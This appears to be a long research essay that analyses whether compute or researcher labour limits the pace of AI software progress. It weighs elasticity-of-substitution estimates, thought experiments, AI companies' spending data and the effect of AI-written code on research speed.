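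Much of this difference arises because the two worlds aren't equally extreme. Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of today's cognitive labour, whereas the abacus supplies 10^−16 of a single chip's computing power. If a company with 1,000 researchers kept only 10^−16 of their labour, it would have about three millionths of a second of one person's thinking per year. Nobody could define a search space or write an evaluator in that time, so adding chips would be as useless as adding researchers in the abacus world. And a company with a ten-thousandth of today's compute could still do a great deal of research. The thought experiments therefore don't establish that compute replaces labour better than labour replaces compute.

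### A model in which only compute sets a limit

Greenblatt's suggestion for sceptics, in which more compute always helps but the benefit of more labour levels off, builds an asymmetry into the model itself. He didn't give a formula, but this one behaves as he described, with K and L both equal to 1 today:

Y = √(K × 100L / (99 + L))

With today's compute, adding labour can make progress at most ten times as fast, but adding compute to today's labour can speed it up without limit. When labour is scarce, the formula is almost the same as Cobb–Douglas, so Bob could match today's pace if he had enough chips.

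This gives a sceptic a consistent position. Cutting labour a hundredfold makes progress ten times slower, so Greenblatt's slow aliens would be slow, and more chips would help them. Raising labour a hundredfold makes progress seven times faster, and raising it without limit adds little more. The sceptic also avoids an awkward implication of the CES function with ρ below 0, which is that today's researchers would soon reach a ceiling however many chips they had.

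Greenblatt pointed out that the model has an odd implication of its own. Suppose a company keeps the number of chips per researcher constant as it grows. Doubling only its labour today would speed up progress by 41%, but the same doubling would add about 2% after both inputs had grown a thousandfold, and about 0.0025% after a millionfold. Under the CES function, the gain would stay the same because it depends only on the ratio of the inputs.

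Researchers probably wouldn't become worthless as long as none of them was short of chips. A company that had doubled in size could split into two companies like the original, and each would need its researchers as much as the original did. A sceptic could answer that the two companies would make many of the same discoveries, and could also cite Davidson's point that larger companies train larger models. If ideas have to be tested on models whose size grows with the company's compute, two half-sized companies couldn't do the work of one big one.

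The search experiments offer limited support for the model. They show that compute can still help when thinking is scarce. But in the formula, doubling compute adds 41% however little labour there is, while in *AutoML-Zero* a hundred times the compute did very little until people had improved the search. If research in general works like that, a shortage of labour can hold back progress too, and the asymmetry is weaker than it is in the model.

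## Does the record of AI companies fit a hard bottleneck?

No AI company has operated with almost no compute, but companies have moved a long way from scarce towards plentiful compute. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since AlexNet in 2012, while the number of people doing frontier research had grown by three or maybe four. After adjusting for the researchers' quality and for the losses when many people work at once, he put the growth in labour at about two orders of magnitude.

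His figures are guesses, but the one for compute is about right for the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which compounds to a factor of between 70 million and a billion over 13 years. Compute for experiments may have grown more slowly.

On Greenblatt's figures, compute per unit of labour has risen by a factor of ten thousand to a million since 2012. He argued that if compute and labour were strong complements, a change that large would mean one of them was nearly worthless either in 2012 or now. Neither seems to have been nearly worthless at either time.

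### Thirteen years of uneven growth

The CES function shows how much weight this argument can bear. Suppose that compute and labour are in balance today, so that 1% more of either speeds up progress by 0.5%. In 2012 compute was 100 million times scarcer, and 1% more labour would have added this much:

| Growth in labour since 2012 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 (Cobb–Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (Greenblatt's adjusted figure) | 0.004% | 0.06% | 0.5% |
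| 1,000-fold | 0.010% | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| 10,000-fold | 0.025% | 0.14% | 0.5% |

With ρ at −0.4, the factory-based value that Epoch AI used, doubling the number of AI researchers in 2012 would have sped up the field by 0.2% to 1.5%. Greenblatt doubted that extra researchers would have helped so little.

A sceptic can reduce the problem by assuming that the inputs were in balance about halfway through the period, so that compute was fairly scarce in 2012 and is fairly plentiful now. With ρ still at −0.4, 1% more labour in 2012 would have added 0.06% to 0.14%, and 1% more compute would add the same today. That's easier to believe, but it ruins the case for a low ceiling. The ceiling on what unlimited labour can achieve depends on how much extra compute adds now, and an effect this small puts the ceiling between 140 and 1,200 times today's pace.

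Greenblatt made a similar point about more recent history. Three or four years earlier, companies had about 100 times less compute, and it seemed obvious to him that more labour would still have helped them. If so, a low ρ implies that labour could now speed research up more than a hundredfold, because compute has grown so much since. His figure is right for ρ = −0.4 if the inputs were in balance then and labour hasn't grown. If labour has grown tenfold, the possible speedup is about 23-fold, still well above the sixfold ceiling that sceptics had derived from the same ρ.

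Davidson found this argument compelling against the simple version of the CES function. It moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2.

### How much do cheaper chips explain?

Another participant in the discussion objected that Greenblatt had left out prices. Compute has become much cheaper while wages have risen, so companies would have bought more chips per researcher even if the two were complements. Only perfect complements would have kept the ratio fixed. Measuring how easily one input replaces the other requires comparing the change in the ratio with the change in prices.

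Suppose compute becomes 100 times cheaper relative to labour. If σ is 0.7, a company will buy 25 times as much compute per researcher, and its compute spending per dollar of wages will fall by three quarters. If σ is 1, it will buy 100 times as much and split its budget as before. If σ is 2, it will buy 10,000 times as much, and its compute spending per dollar of wages will rise a hundredfold. Greenblatt himself had noticed that if compute and labour were complements, AI companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, which he thought was very false.

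The objection is correct in principle, but cheaper chips can't explain much of the shift. By Barnett's figure, the computing power a dollar buys rises 1.3-fold a year, or about thirtyfold over 13 years. With a σ of 0.7 and steady wages, that would have raised compute per researcher about elevenfold, far less than ten-thousandfold. Even if wages rose fivefold, a shift as large as Greenblatt's would need a σ of about 2 to 3. This crude estimate implies that compute and labour are substitutes and that there is no ceiling.

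### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu made the same comparison with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wanted to do. The CES function then gives this equation, in which K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute:

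ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

The logarithms (ln) make σ the slope of a straight line through the data. Each company gets its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within companies over time, not from differences between them. The data has 27 observations, one per company per year, although the years listed for the four companies add up to only 25.

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Their best sources for wages were the financial statements of DeepMind for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI for 2016 to 2018, and they filled the gaps with job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They calculated the price of compute by dividing the rent of the chips each company was probably using by the number of operations those chips could perform. No company publishes its research compute, so they added up the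 training compute of the models each company released in a year and took a third of the total.

They estimated σ at 2.58. Allowing for their uncertainty about the data, the 95% range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9. The whole range is above 1, which means that compute and researchers are substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute as an input with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute of the frontier training run. They did this because researchers need to know what will work in the largest models, so an experiment on a tiny model may have been informative in 2014 and useless in 2024. They also multiplied the number of experiments by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, the constant is 1,000. Its value doesn't affect the estimate as long as it stays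 the same over time.

With T for training compute, the equation becomes:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T)

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. Its 95% range extends to about 0.7, so it is also only just compatible with the figure for American manufacturing and a ceiling of five or six times today's pace.

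### Why the same records give opposite answers

An invented company, with a near-frontier experiment defined as 1% of the largest training run, shows how this can happen:

| | Start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wage of one researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Compute for experiments | 100 | 100,000 |
| Price of one unit of compute | 1 | 0.1 |
| Compute for the largest training run | 100 | 100,000 |
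| Near-frontier experiments the company can run | 100 | 100 |
| Price of one near-frontier experiment | 1 | 100 |

Compute became ten times cheaper relative to labour, and the company now uses 100 times as much of it per researcher, which gives a σ of 2. But near-frontier experiments became 100 times more expensive relative to labour, and the company now runs a tenth as many per researcher, which gives a σ of 0.5.

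The company's spending on compute rose a hundredfold while its wage bill rose tenfold. If the input is compute, which was getting cheaper, the company spent a growing share of its budget on it, as buyers do with substitutes. But if the input is near-frontier experiments, the growing share went to something that was getting more expensive, which happens when buyers can't manage without it. We can't tell which description is right from company accounts alone, because that depends on how large an experiment has to be before researchers learn anything from it.

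Whitfill and Wu note that the raw-compute version has somewhat better data, but they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to. They argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ. They concede that this test is far from conclusive.

The test is also weak because research compute in their data is always a third of training compute. Adding training compute to the equation therefore puts the numerator of K/L, the ratio the equation is meant to explain, on both sides. Training compute would then account for most of the variation whichever version was true. That leaves only the headcounts to explain, so the −0.10 means that companies with a given amount of training compute didn't employ fewer people when labour became relatively more expensive.

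A simpler calculation with the near-frontier model gives a higher σ. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, as is assumed in the data, σ equals the growth rate of staff divided by the growth rate of an experiment's price relative to wages, with both rates in logarithms. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. Training compute in the field grew four- to fivefold a year, while the price of each operation fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If wages were steady, σ is between 0.5 and 1, which is consistent with anything from a ceiling of twice today's pace to practically no ceiling. The regression gives a lower figure partly because it estimates the coefficient on training compute freely, although the model requires that coefficient to equal 1 − σ.

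### How stable are the estimates?

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods:

| | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using only wage differences that track local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

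They left out 2024 in case AI systems had already begun to help with research, and singled out DeepMind because its wage data are the best. They also used local wages as a check because pay and compute can rise together even if higher wages don't lead companies to buy chips. For example, if researchers become better at using compute, companies may both pay them more and give them more chips.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar in every case, but the last raw-compute figure is below 1, which makes the inputs complements. With α at 0.5, it implies a ceiling of about 330 times today's pace, though its margin of error includes 1, which would mean no ceiling. They say only that they calculated compute prices differently for this check. One adjustment they have discussed with readers treats better algorithms as cheaper compute, since an efficient algorithm gets more out of every operation.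 But better algorithms also give each employee more effective compute. If both trends are steady, correcting both sides of the equation moves an estimate above 1 closer to 1 but not below it.

The weakest part of the data is the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. It rests on the press report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* notes that it isn't entirely clear what those two figures mean. If final training runs took only a tenth of development compute, as Epoch AI estimates, then experiments and other development work used nine times as much compute as the final runs, not a third as much.

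An error in the level of research compute doesn't by itself bias the estimate of σ. One reader calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million over 2023 and 2024, when the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. The authors replied that σ wouldn't be biased if the estimates of research compute were too low by the same factor throughout, or at least by a factor unrelated to prices.

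If the ratio of research compute to training compute drifted over time, the raw-compute estimate would be biased. For example, it would be about 0.7 too high if research compute grew by a tenth of the factor that training compute did while labour became 30 times more expensive relative to compute. The near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They therefore had no data on how that number varied, even though they were trying to measure how companies trade experiments against staff.

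Other growth figures give different answers for raw compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025 and its staff about 2.3-fold. If each operation became 1.3 times cheaper every year, σ would be about 1.7. Cunningham and colleagues use a growth rate of about threefold a year for both experimental compute and staff. If the two rates were exactly equal, compute per employee stayed constant while compute got cheaper, and σ would be about zero even without considering near-frontier experiments. These are rounded rates over a few years, so they give poor estimates of σ. But they show that a small error in the growth rate of research compute can make compute and staff look like complements instead of substitutes.

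Ho and Whitfill point out that AI companies build on ideas from universities, whose staff and compute would be missing from even perfect company accounts. Like the factory estimates, the companies' figures also count employees without accounting for how fast or how well they think.

### What the estimates imply for Bob and the abacus

Neither main estimate gives believable results when one input is nearly absent. With a σ of 2.58 and α at 0.5, researchers with no compute would keep about a third of today's pace. Bob, who supplies a ten-thousandth of today's thinking, would also keep about a third of today's pace, with nearly all of the progress coming from the chips in his data centre. Even at the bottom of the estimate's range, a σ of 1.3, research without compute would run at about 5% of today's pace. That is still too high, because a company with only an abacus couldn't complete a useful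 training run.

A σ of zero is just as hard to accept. It would mean that a company with exactly the right mix of staff and near-frontier experiments would gain nothing from hiring a brilliant researcher, and that any other company could cut back on one of the two inputs without slowing its research.

Greenblatt aimed his historical argument at strong complements, but it also counts against a σ as high as 2.58, because strong substitutes would also have made one of the inputs nearly worthless. At that σ, if compute and labour are in balance today, 1% more compute in 2012 would have sped up research by less than 0.004%, because nearly all progress would have come from labour. But AlexNet owed much of its success to the graphics chips that trained it. A σ close to 1 fits the history of raw compute better than either extreme.

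Either 2.58 or zero could still describe how companies responded to price changes in those ten years. As with the factory estimates, the problem is extrapolation. Compute might replace labour quite easily within the range companies have experienced but hardly at all outside it, and 27 observations can't reveal such a change.

### Does research need near-frontier experiments?

A sceptic can answer Greenblatt's history by treating near-frontier experiments as the input. Compute has grown by eight orders of magnitude, but the largest training run has grown by roughly as much, so the number of near-frontier experiments has hardly risen. Davidson guessed that this number had fallen a little over the previous decade, while labour had grown about a hundredfold, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. If the number of experiments had stayed constant while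 labour grew tenfold, then with a ρ of −0.4 the gain from 1% more labour would have fallen from 0.5% to 0.28%. Experiments would limit progress more than before, but researchers would still be useful, which Davidson thought was roughly realistic. The need for near-frontier experiments would also explain why companies spend so much on compute, since they have to buy more every year just to run the same number.

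Better algorithms don't relieve this shortage the way they relieve a shortage of ordinary experiments. Davidson argues in a note for Forethought that compute can't be a fixed limit, because a company that makes its algorithms twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and its largest training run also takes 100 units. An experiment at 1% of that size takes one unit, so the company can run 100 of them. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, training the same small model takes half a unit, and the company can run 200 such experiments. But its largest training run still uses 100 units, now to produce a better model, so an experiment at 1% of that run still takes one unit and the company can run only 100.

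The company could avoid this by not training a better model for a while. If it used each improvement to train a model of the same capability with less compute, near-frontier experiments would need less compute too, and it could run more of them to search for further improvements. A company with strong competitors might not want to wait.

One of Davidson's two replies to the sceptic was that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments, because they might learn to extrapolate from runs that use an ever smaller fraction of the company's compute. Barnett's catalogue gives this some support because it contains many discoveries that took little compute, though it leaves out most of the later checks of those discoveries in large models.

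Davidson also thought the sceptic's argument "proves too much". Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and he thought it hadn't.

Recent growth rates show how large the effect should have been. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of the AI chip stock at about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate and the four- to fivefold annual growth of training runs had both held for a decade, near-frontier experiments would have become 7 to 64 times scarcer. If experiments and labour were perfect complements, progress would have slowed by the same factor. With a ρ of −0.4, a balanced starting point and ten times the labour, it would have slowed by a factor of 2 to 14.

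A slowdown at the lower end might go unnoticed, though one at the upper end would be hard to miss. Ho and Whitfill note that they have only an average rate of software progress, and that the evidence that this rate is constant is quite weak. Progress may even have sped up with newer models that reason at length before they answer.

Another reader answered that each leading company might run as many near-frontier experiments as ever, even though the world as a whole may run fewer and companies share fewer of their results. A company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still run 500 experiments at 0.1% of the model's size for another $50 million. Companies have kept up by taking a growing share of the world's chips.

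Davidson tentatively doubted this. He thought that OpenAI's biggest training runs took much less than a tenth of its compute in 2015, and that this was no longer true. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the early share, but if it rose from 1% to the 10% that Epoch AI estimates for 2024, OpenAI's compute could cover only about a tenth as many near-frontier experiments in 2024 as in the early years.

### Has anyone settled it since?

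No later study has replaced the 2025 estimates. A September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, calls the earlier findings inconclusive and says it's still unclear whether larger training runs require more compute for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, cites the 2025 estimates for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to labour, and leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

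Repeating the regression with newer data would be harder. Whitfill and Wu could treat staff as the only source of cognitive labour because AI systems contributed little before 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Headcount no longer measures all the cognitive labour in a company's research, because some of that labour now comes from its research compute.

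Experiments would avoid many of these problems. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how many innovations they produce. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly vary both labour and compute across teams. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. But testing whether the results hold at the frontier takes a frontier company's compute, which few organisations have.

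The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. In principle, the three answers are enough to calculate σ, the weight α and the loss from having more people work at once. But if doubling both inputs doubles progress and the inputs are in balance, doubling the researchers alone adds 38% at a ρ of −0.4, 41% under Cobb–Douglas and 47% at a σ of 2.58. A manager could rule out perfect complements, where the gain would be zero, but could hardly tell 38% from 41%. Asking about 100 times the researchers would separate those two cases much better, because progress would be about four times as fast at a ρ of −0.4 and ten times as fast under Cobb–Douglas, but no manager has experienced an increase like that.

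## Is compute or labour the tighter limit at AI companies today?

Managers put a value on one more researcher whenever they hire, and on more compute whenever they rent chips, though they may not be able to say what a hundred times as many researchers would be worth. The salaries and chip rental prices they pay are evidence about bottlenecks, because a company at a hard bottleneck would pay almost nothing for more of the input it already has plenty of.

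A company that wants the most progress for its money will shift its spending towards whichever input adds more per dollar. It will stop when the last dollar adds the same amount either way, and at that point:

(elasticity of progress to compute) / (elasticity of progress to labour) = (spending on compute) / (spending on labour)

A company that spends twice as much on compute as on staff should therefore gain twice as much from 1% more compute as from 1% more staff, which makes compute its tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues use this result to measure how fast research effort grows, by averaging the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. If doubling both inputs would double progress, compute's share of the budget also equals the elasticity that sets the ceiling for a given ρ.

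We can't infer ρ from spending shares alone. A bakery that needs exactly one baker per oven also spends a lot on both, even though a baker without an oven is worth nothing to it. To rule out this case, we would need to see a company pay for more of one input while the other stayed fixed. AI companies are fairly close to this situation, because they order much of their compute a year or more ahead but can hire people at any time. If compute were a hard bottleneck, hiring a researcher long before the next chips arrived would bring no immediate benefit, but a company might still do so to have the researcher ready when they arrive.

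### What do companies spend on chips and staff?

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the other two thirds, its elasticity would be 0.67. The ceiling would then be 2.8 times the present pace if ρ is −0.4, and 7.6 times if ρ is −0.2.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before going public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. It spent $2.38 billion of this on serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use of its model Claude, about five times as much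 as in the first half of 2025.

The accounts also give a rough upper limit for spending on research staff. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, so Anthropic's operating costs were about $17 billion. About $8 billion of this went on things other than compute. The profit margins that Tom's Hardware calculated imply that marketing and fees to sales partners took around $3 billion of that $8 billion. The remaining $5 billion or so covered research salaries and all other costs, so compute probably took at least half of Anthropic's research spending.

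The true cost of research compute may be much higher than its rent. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could instead earn money from every chip it uses for research. It earned an average of nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute for paying customers, though the next customer might bring in less. If Anthropic valued research compute at just three times its cost, compute would make up nearly 80% of the value of its research inputs.

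These figures are also biased in the other direction, because they include compute that isn't used for experiments. Some of it trains the final models, which even Bob would pay for. Some runs Claude for Anthropic's own engineers, so it supplies cognitive labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any company spends on AI that helps with research. If that amount is large, salaries understate labour's share of the budget.

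### Do high salaries show that labour is scarce?

The high pay of top researchers, which Davidson cited as a sign that compute isn't a hard bottleneck, is weak evidence of the value of labour as a whole. A company might pay its best researcher a very high salary and gain almost nothing from hiring another hundred average ones. It might also pay partly to get knowledge from a rival, or to stop the rival from using that researcher.

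We should also expect high pay if compute is scarce and some people are unusually good at using it. Someone who got 1% more out of Anthropic's $5.93 billion of compute would be worth about $59 million in six months. High pay for this reason is still evidence against a hard bottleneck today, because it means that better thinking can get more out of a fixed supply of chips. It doesn't show how much more, and a company whose experiments were already nearly perfect would have no reason to pay for better thinking.

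Salaries can understate the value of labour too. If a company can't find as many good researchers as it wants at the going wage, each one it hires is worth more than their salary. Wages are also evidence only about the value of adding slightly more of today's labour, whereas forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend on much faster researchers, whom nobody can hire yet.

### What do researchers think limits them?

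Forethought asked the five researchers it interviewed in 2024 to imagine that the company had enough extra compute to run the AI copies without drawing on its usual supply. Each copy could do whatever an employee with a computer and an internet connection could do. The researchers first discussed how much faster the copies would have finished one of their own projects that had lasted at least a month. Then they estimated how quickly the company would achieve what would normally take three, ten or thirty years.

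Their answer of 2 to 20 times faster was about AI progress as a whole, including the gains from larger training runs. Those gains would continue at their usual rate in the scenario, so software progress would have to speed up by more than the total. If software and larger training runs each provide half of today's progress, software progress would have to be 3 times as fast to double the total rate, and 39 times as fast to increase it twentyfold.

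Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, but the details of their answers suggest that the limit depends on the experiment. In small experiments, the main constraint is usually the time people take to write the code. Large ones depend more on compute, because researchers have already removed most of the bugs in smaller versions. One researcher said that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular use, is limited by talent rather than compute.

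The researchers disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One thought that people were already good at it and that random noise in the results limited further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments produced most of the value, so AI researchers who picked more of those could achieve much more with the same chips. This disagreement matters more than the headline range because it concerns whether thinking can replace compute or only help plan experiments that still need it.

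Greenblatt instead considered a cut in compute. He estimated that researchers with a tenth as much would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. He based this on guesses and some poll questions, not measurements. Under Cobb–Douglas, his estimate implies exponents of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour, which would make labour the tighter limit.

Even so, compute could have driven most of the recent growth in research effort. Greenblatt estimated that compute grew fourfold a year while effective labour grew only 1.6-fold, after allowing for less experienced staff and duplicated work. With his exponents, compute accounts for about two thirds of the growth.

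His figure is hard to reconcile with what companies spend. If compute's elasticity were two thirds, in line with the older spending estimate, a tenfold cut in compute would slow research by a factor of 4.6 under Cobb–Douglas. Companies may be buying much of their compute for purposes other than software progress, or they may be unable to hire as many good researchers as they want. Researchers may also underestimate how much they depend on compute.

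Davidson cited a survey of eight researchers, who expected a sixfold speedup if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. A ρ of −0.4 is compatible with that speedup if the elasticity to compute is 0.4 instead of 0.5.

### What would a deeper cut reveal?

Greenblatt's estimate gives one point on a curve, and many curves pass through it. With a ρ of −0.4, research also becomes 2.5 times slower after a tenfold cut if compute's elasticity is 0.29 today. The ceiling is then about 22 times the present pace, whereas Cobb–Douglas has none. The curves in this table all agree about a tenfold cut:

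| ρ | Elasticity to compute today | Slowdown from 10 times less compute | From 100 times less | From 1,000 times less | Ceiling from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.17 | 2.5 | 18 | 168 | 6 |
| −0.4 | 0.29 | 2.5 | 10 | 66 | 22 |
| −0.2 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 8 | 34 | 208 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0.40 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 | none |

A thousandfold cut would separate them clearly. Research would be 16 times slower under Cobb–Douglas and 66 times slower with a ρ of −0.4.

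A company could also use the result to estimate how much a thousandfold increase in labour would help, even though it couldn't hire that many people. Suppose that multiplying both compute and labour by some number multiplies the rate of progress by the same number. A company with its usual compute and a thousand times its usual staff has a thousand times as much of both inputs as one with a thousandth of the compute and its usual staff, so it progresses a thousand times faster. If the company with less compute were 16 times slower than today's company, the one with more staff would be about 63 times faster than today's. If the company with less compute were 66 times slower, the one with more staff would be only about 15 times faster. This reasoning doesn't require the CES function.

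The experiment would still be difficult to interpret. A team with a thousandth of the usual compute would need time to change its methods and would have to work without results from colleagues with more chips. Somebody would also have to test its discoveries in large models, which would use the compute that the experiment was meant to remove. The scaling assumption could also fail, because a thousand times as many staff would duplicate many of each other's discoveries.

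A tenfold cut would be much easier to try, but small errors in measuring the slowdown would change the ceiling a lot. With a ρ of −0.4, a slowdown of 2 times rather than 2.5 would raise the ceiling from 22 to 49, and a slowdown of 3 times would lower it to 12. Greenblatt's figure could easily be wrong by that much.

### Do the slow corporations fit?

Greenblatt's guesses about SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp, the imaginary companies with much less and much more thinking than NormalCorp, are another test of these curves. The table below uses the penalties for large teams that he applied to those companies. With these penalties, 30 copies of an employee in the Forethought scenario are worth about as much as one employee working 2.8 times as fast.

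| | Researchers' guess | Cobb–Douglas, elasticity to compute 0.4 | ρ = −0.4, elasticity to compute 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp, compared with NormalCorp | at least 10 times slower | 20 times slower | 75 times slower |
| AutomatedCorp, compared with NormalCorp | about 20 times faster | 21 times faster | 11 times faster |
| Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour, with no penalty for large teams | 2 to 20 times faster | 59 times faster | 15 times faster |
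| The same increase, with a penalty | 2 to 20 times faster | 14 times faster | 9 times faster |

Cobb–Douglas matches Greenblatt's best guess for AutomatedCorp almost exactly, which isn't surprising since he made both estimates. The curve with a ceiling also gives AutomatedCorp an 11-fold speedup. Someone can therefore accept the value of ρ from the factory studies, reject Greenblatt's symmetry, and still expect research to become ten times faster. A sceptic who expects a much smaller speedup has to dispute the 2.5-fold figure or the effective amount of labour at AutomatedCorp.

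The guesses about SlowCorp may reflect hardware limits as well as a shortage of labour. One reader imagined SlowCorp with 200,000 chips for 50 years instead of 500 million for a week, and with staff who worked only a few hours each year. The total compute was the same, but the reader expected this version to achieve far more, because ten times as many chips can't usually make a training run ten times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland ask people to ignore such differences between the companies' hardware, but this reader tried and couldn't. If other people can't either, some of SlowCorp's apparent slowness comes from the time its computers need.

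Davidson raised a different objection, that the comparison holds total compute constant when the number of near-frontier experiments may matter instead. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could train smaller models. If it aimed for a final training run of 10^25 operations instead of 10^28, it could run a thousand times as many experiments at any given fraction of the final size. He estimated that using the smaller run would set the company back a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress. At twenty times the normal pace, the company would make that up in two or three months.

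Davidson agreed that this strategy was plausible, but doubted that it could work with models of every size. He asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on a model as small as GPT-2. AutomatedCorp's smaller models would be far larger than GPT-2, so his objection matters only if the next important ideas need even larger models.

### Why hasn't AI-written code sped progress up more?

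By 2026, AI companies had begun something like the experiment Greenblatt had imagined. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and that the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both are Anthropic's own figures, from a prospectus meant to attract investors.

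If 45 times the code meant 45 times the cognitive labour, research with the same compute would be about ten times faster under Cobb–Douglas with an elasticity to compute of 0.4, and more than seven times faster with a ρ of −0.4 and an elasticity of 0.29. But no published measure shows a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress since AI systems began to write most of the code.

A severe shortage of compute could explain this. With a ρ of −0.4, a 45-fold increase in labour would less than double the pace of research if compute's elasticity were above 0.69. An elasticity of 0.69 is close to the older spending estimate of two thirds. But it implies that a tenfold cut in compute would make research six times slower, far more than Greenblatt's figure of 2.5. Anthropic's spending on research compute also rose about fivefold in a year, so its researchers weren't running all this new code on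 a fixed stock of chips.

More likely, the amount of code is a poor measure of thinking. Once code takes little effort to write, engineers will ask for a lot that wasn't worth writing before, such as extra tests or single-use tools. Some of the code will also go into products for customers. And if researchers had spent a third of their time coding, making it instant would let them do only 1.5 times as much work, which would speed up progress by about 30% on either curve. Under Cobb–Douglas with Greenblatt's exponents, faster coding alone would double the pace only if they had spent more than two thirds of their time on it.

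The remaining work might then be the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI systems might lack "taste", the ability to judge which ideas to pursue. If so, a company could have far more code than it needed and still be short of cognitive labour. Slow progress despite abundant AI-written code would then be evidence of a labour bottleneck, and more chips for experiments might do little to relieve it.

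*TasteVal* (2026) tests more directly whether extra thinking still helps when compute for experiments is limited. It used Claude Opus 5 as the researcher at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. The paper reports results as a compute multiplier, which expresses an improvement as the amount of extra compute it is worth. As the model did more thinking, the multiplier rose and the model searched the research literature much more widely.

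So more thinking still helped in those experiments, which a hard compute bottleneck would have prevented. But four settings of a single model can't show where the gains would stop, and an AI system that starts with too little thinking may have easy improvements to make. Experiments small enough for such a test may also depend less on compute than those that decide how a company trains its largest models.

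Measurement problems could explain part of the puzzle. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software makes training 3.5 times as efficient each year, and another that puts the figure at ten times. Both cover all the methods that go into a model, not just those for its first phase of training. On a logarithmic scale, the second pace is 1.8 times the first, so the gap between the estimates is almost as large as the doubling that people are looking for. Estimates of training compute are especially uncertain for models released since 2024, which are the ones that AI-written code could have improved.

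Ideas get harder to find, so progress might also have slowed without AI's help, and an unchanged pace could hide a real increase in productivity. METR notes that companies have released much more data about AI's role in their research over the past six months, but could release more. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the share of technical advances that AI systems produce, which would be more informative about cognitive labour than the share of code they write. They also ask how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) states that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier AI research.

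## What changes when the researchers are AI systems that run on compute?

In the abacus world, AI companies lose their chips but keep their staff. A company whose researchers were AI systems would lose its researchers too, because they would run on the same chips as its experiments. At roughly 200 billion operations a word, the man with the abacus would need over 60,000 years to calculate one word of an AI researcher's thoughts.

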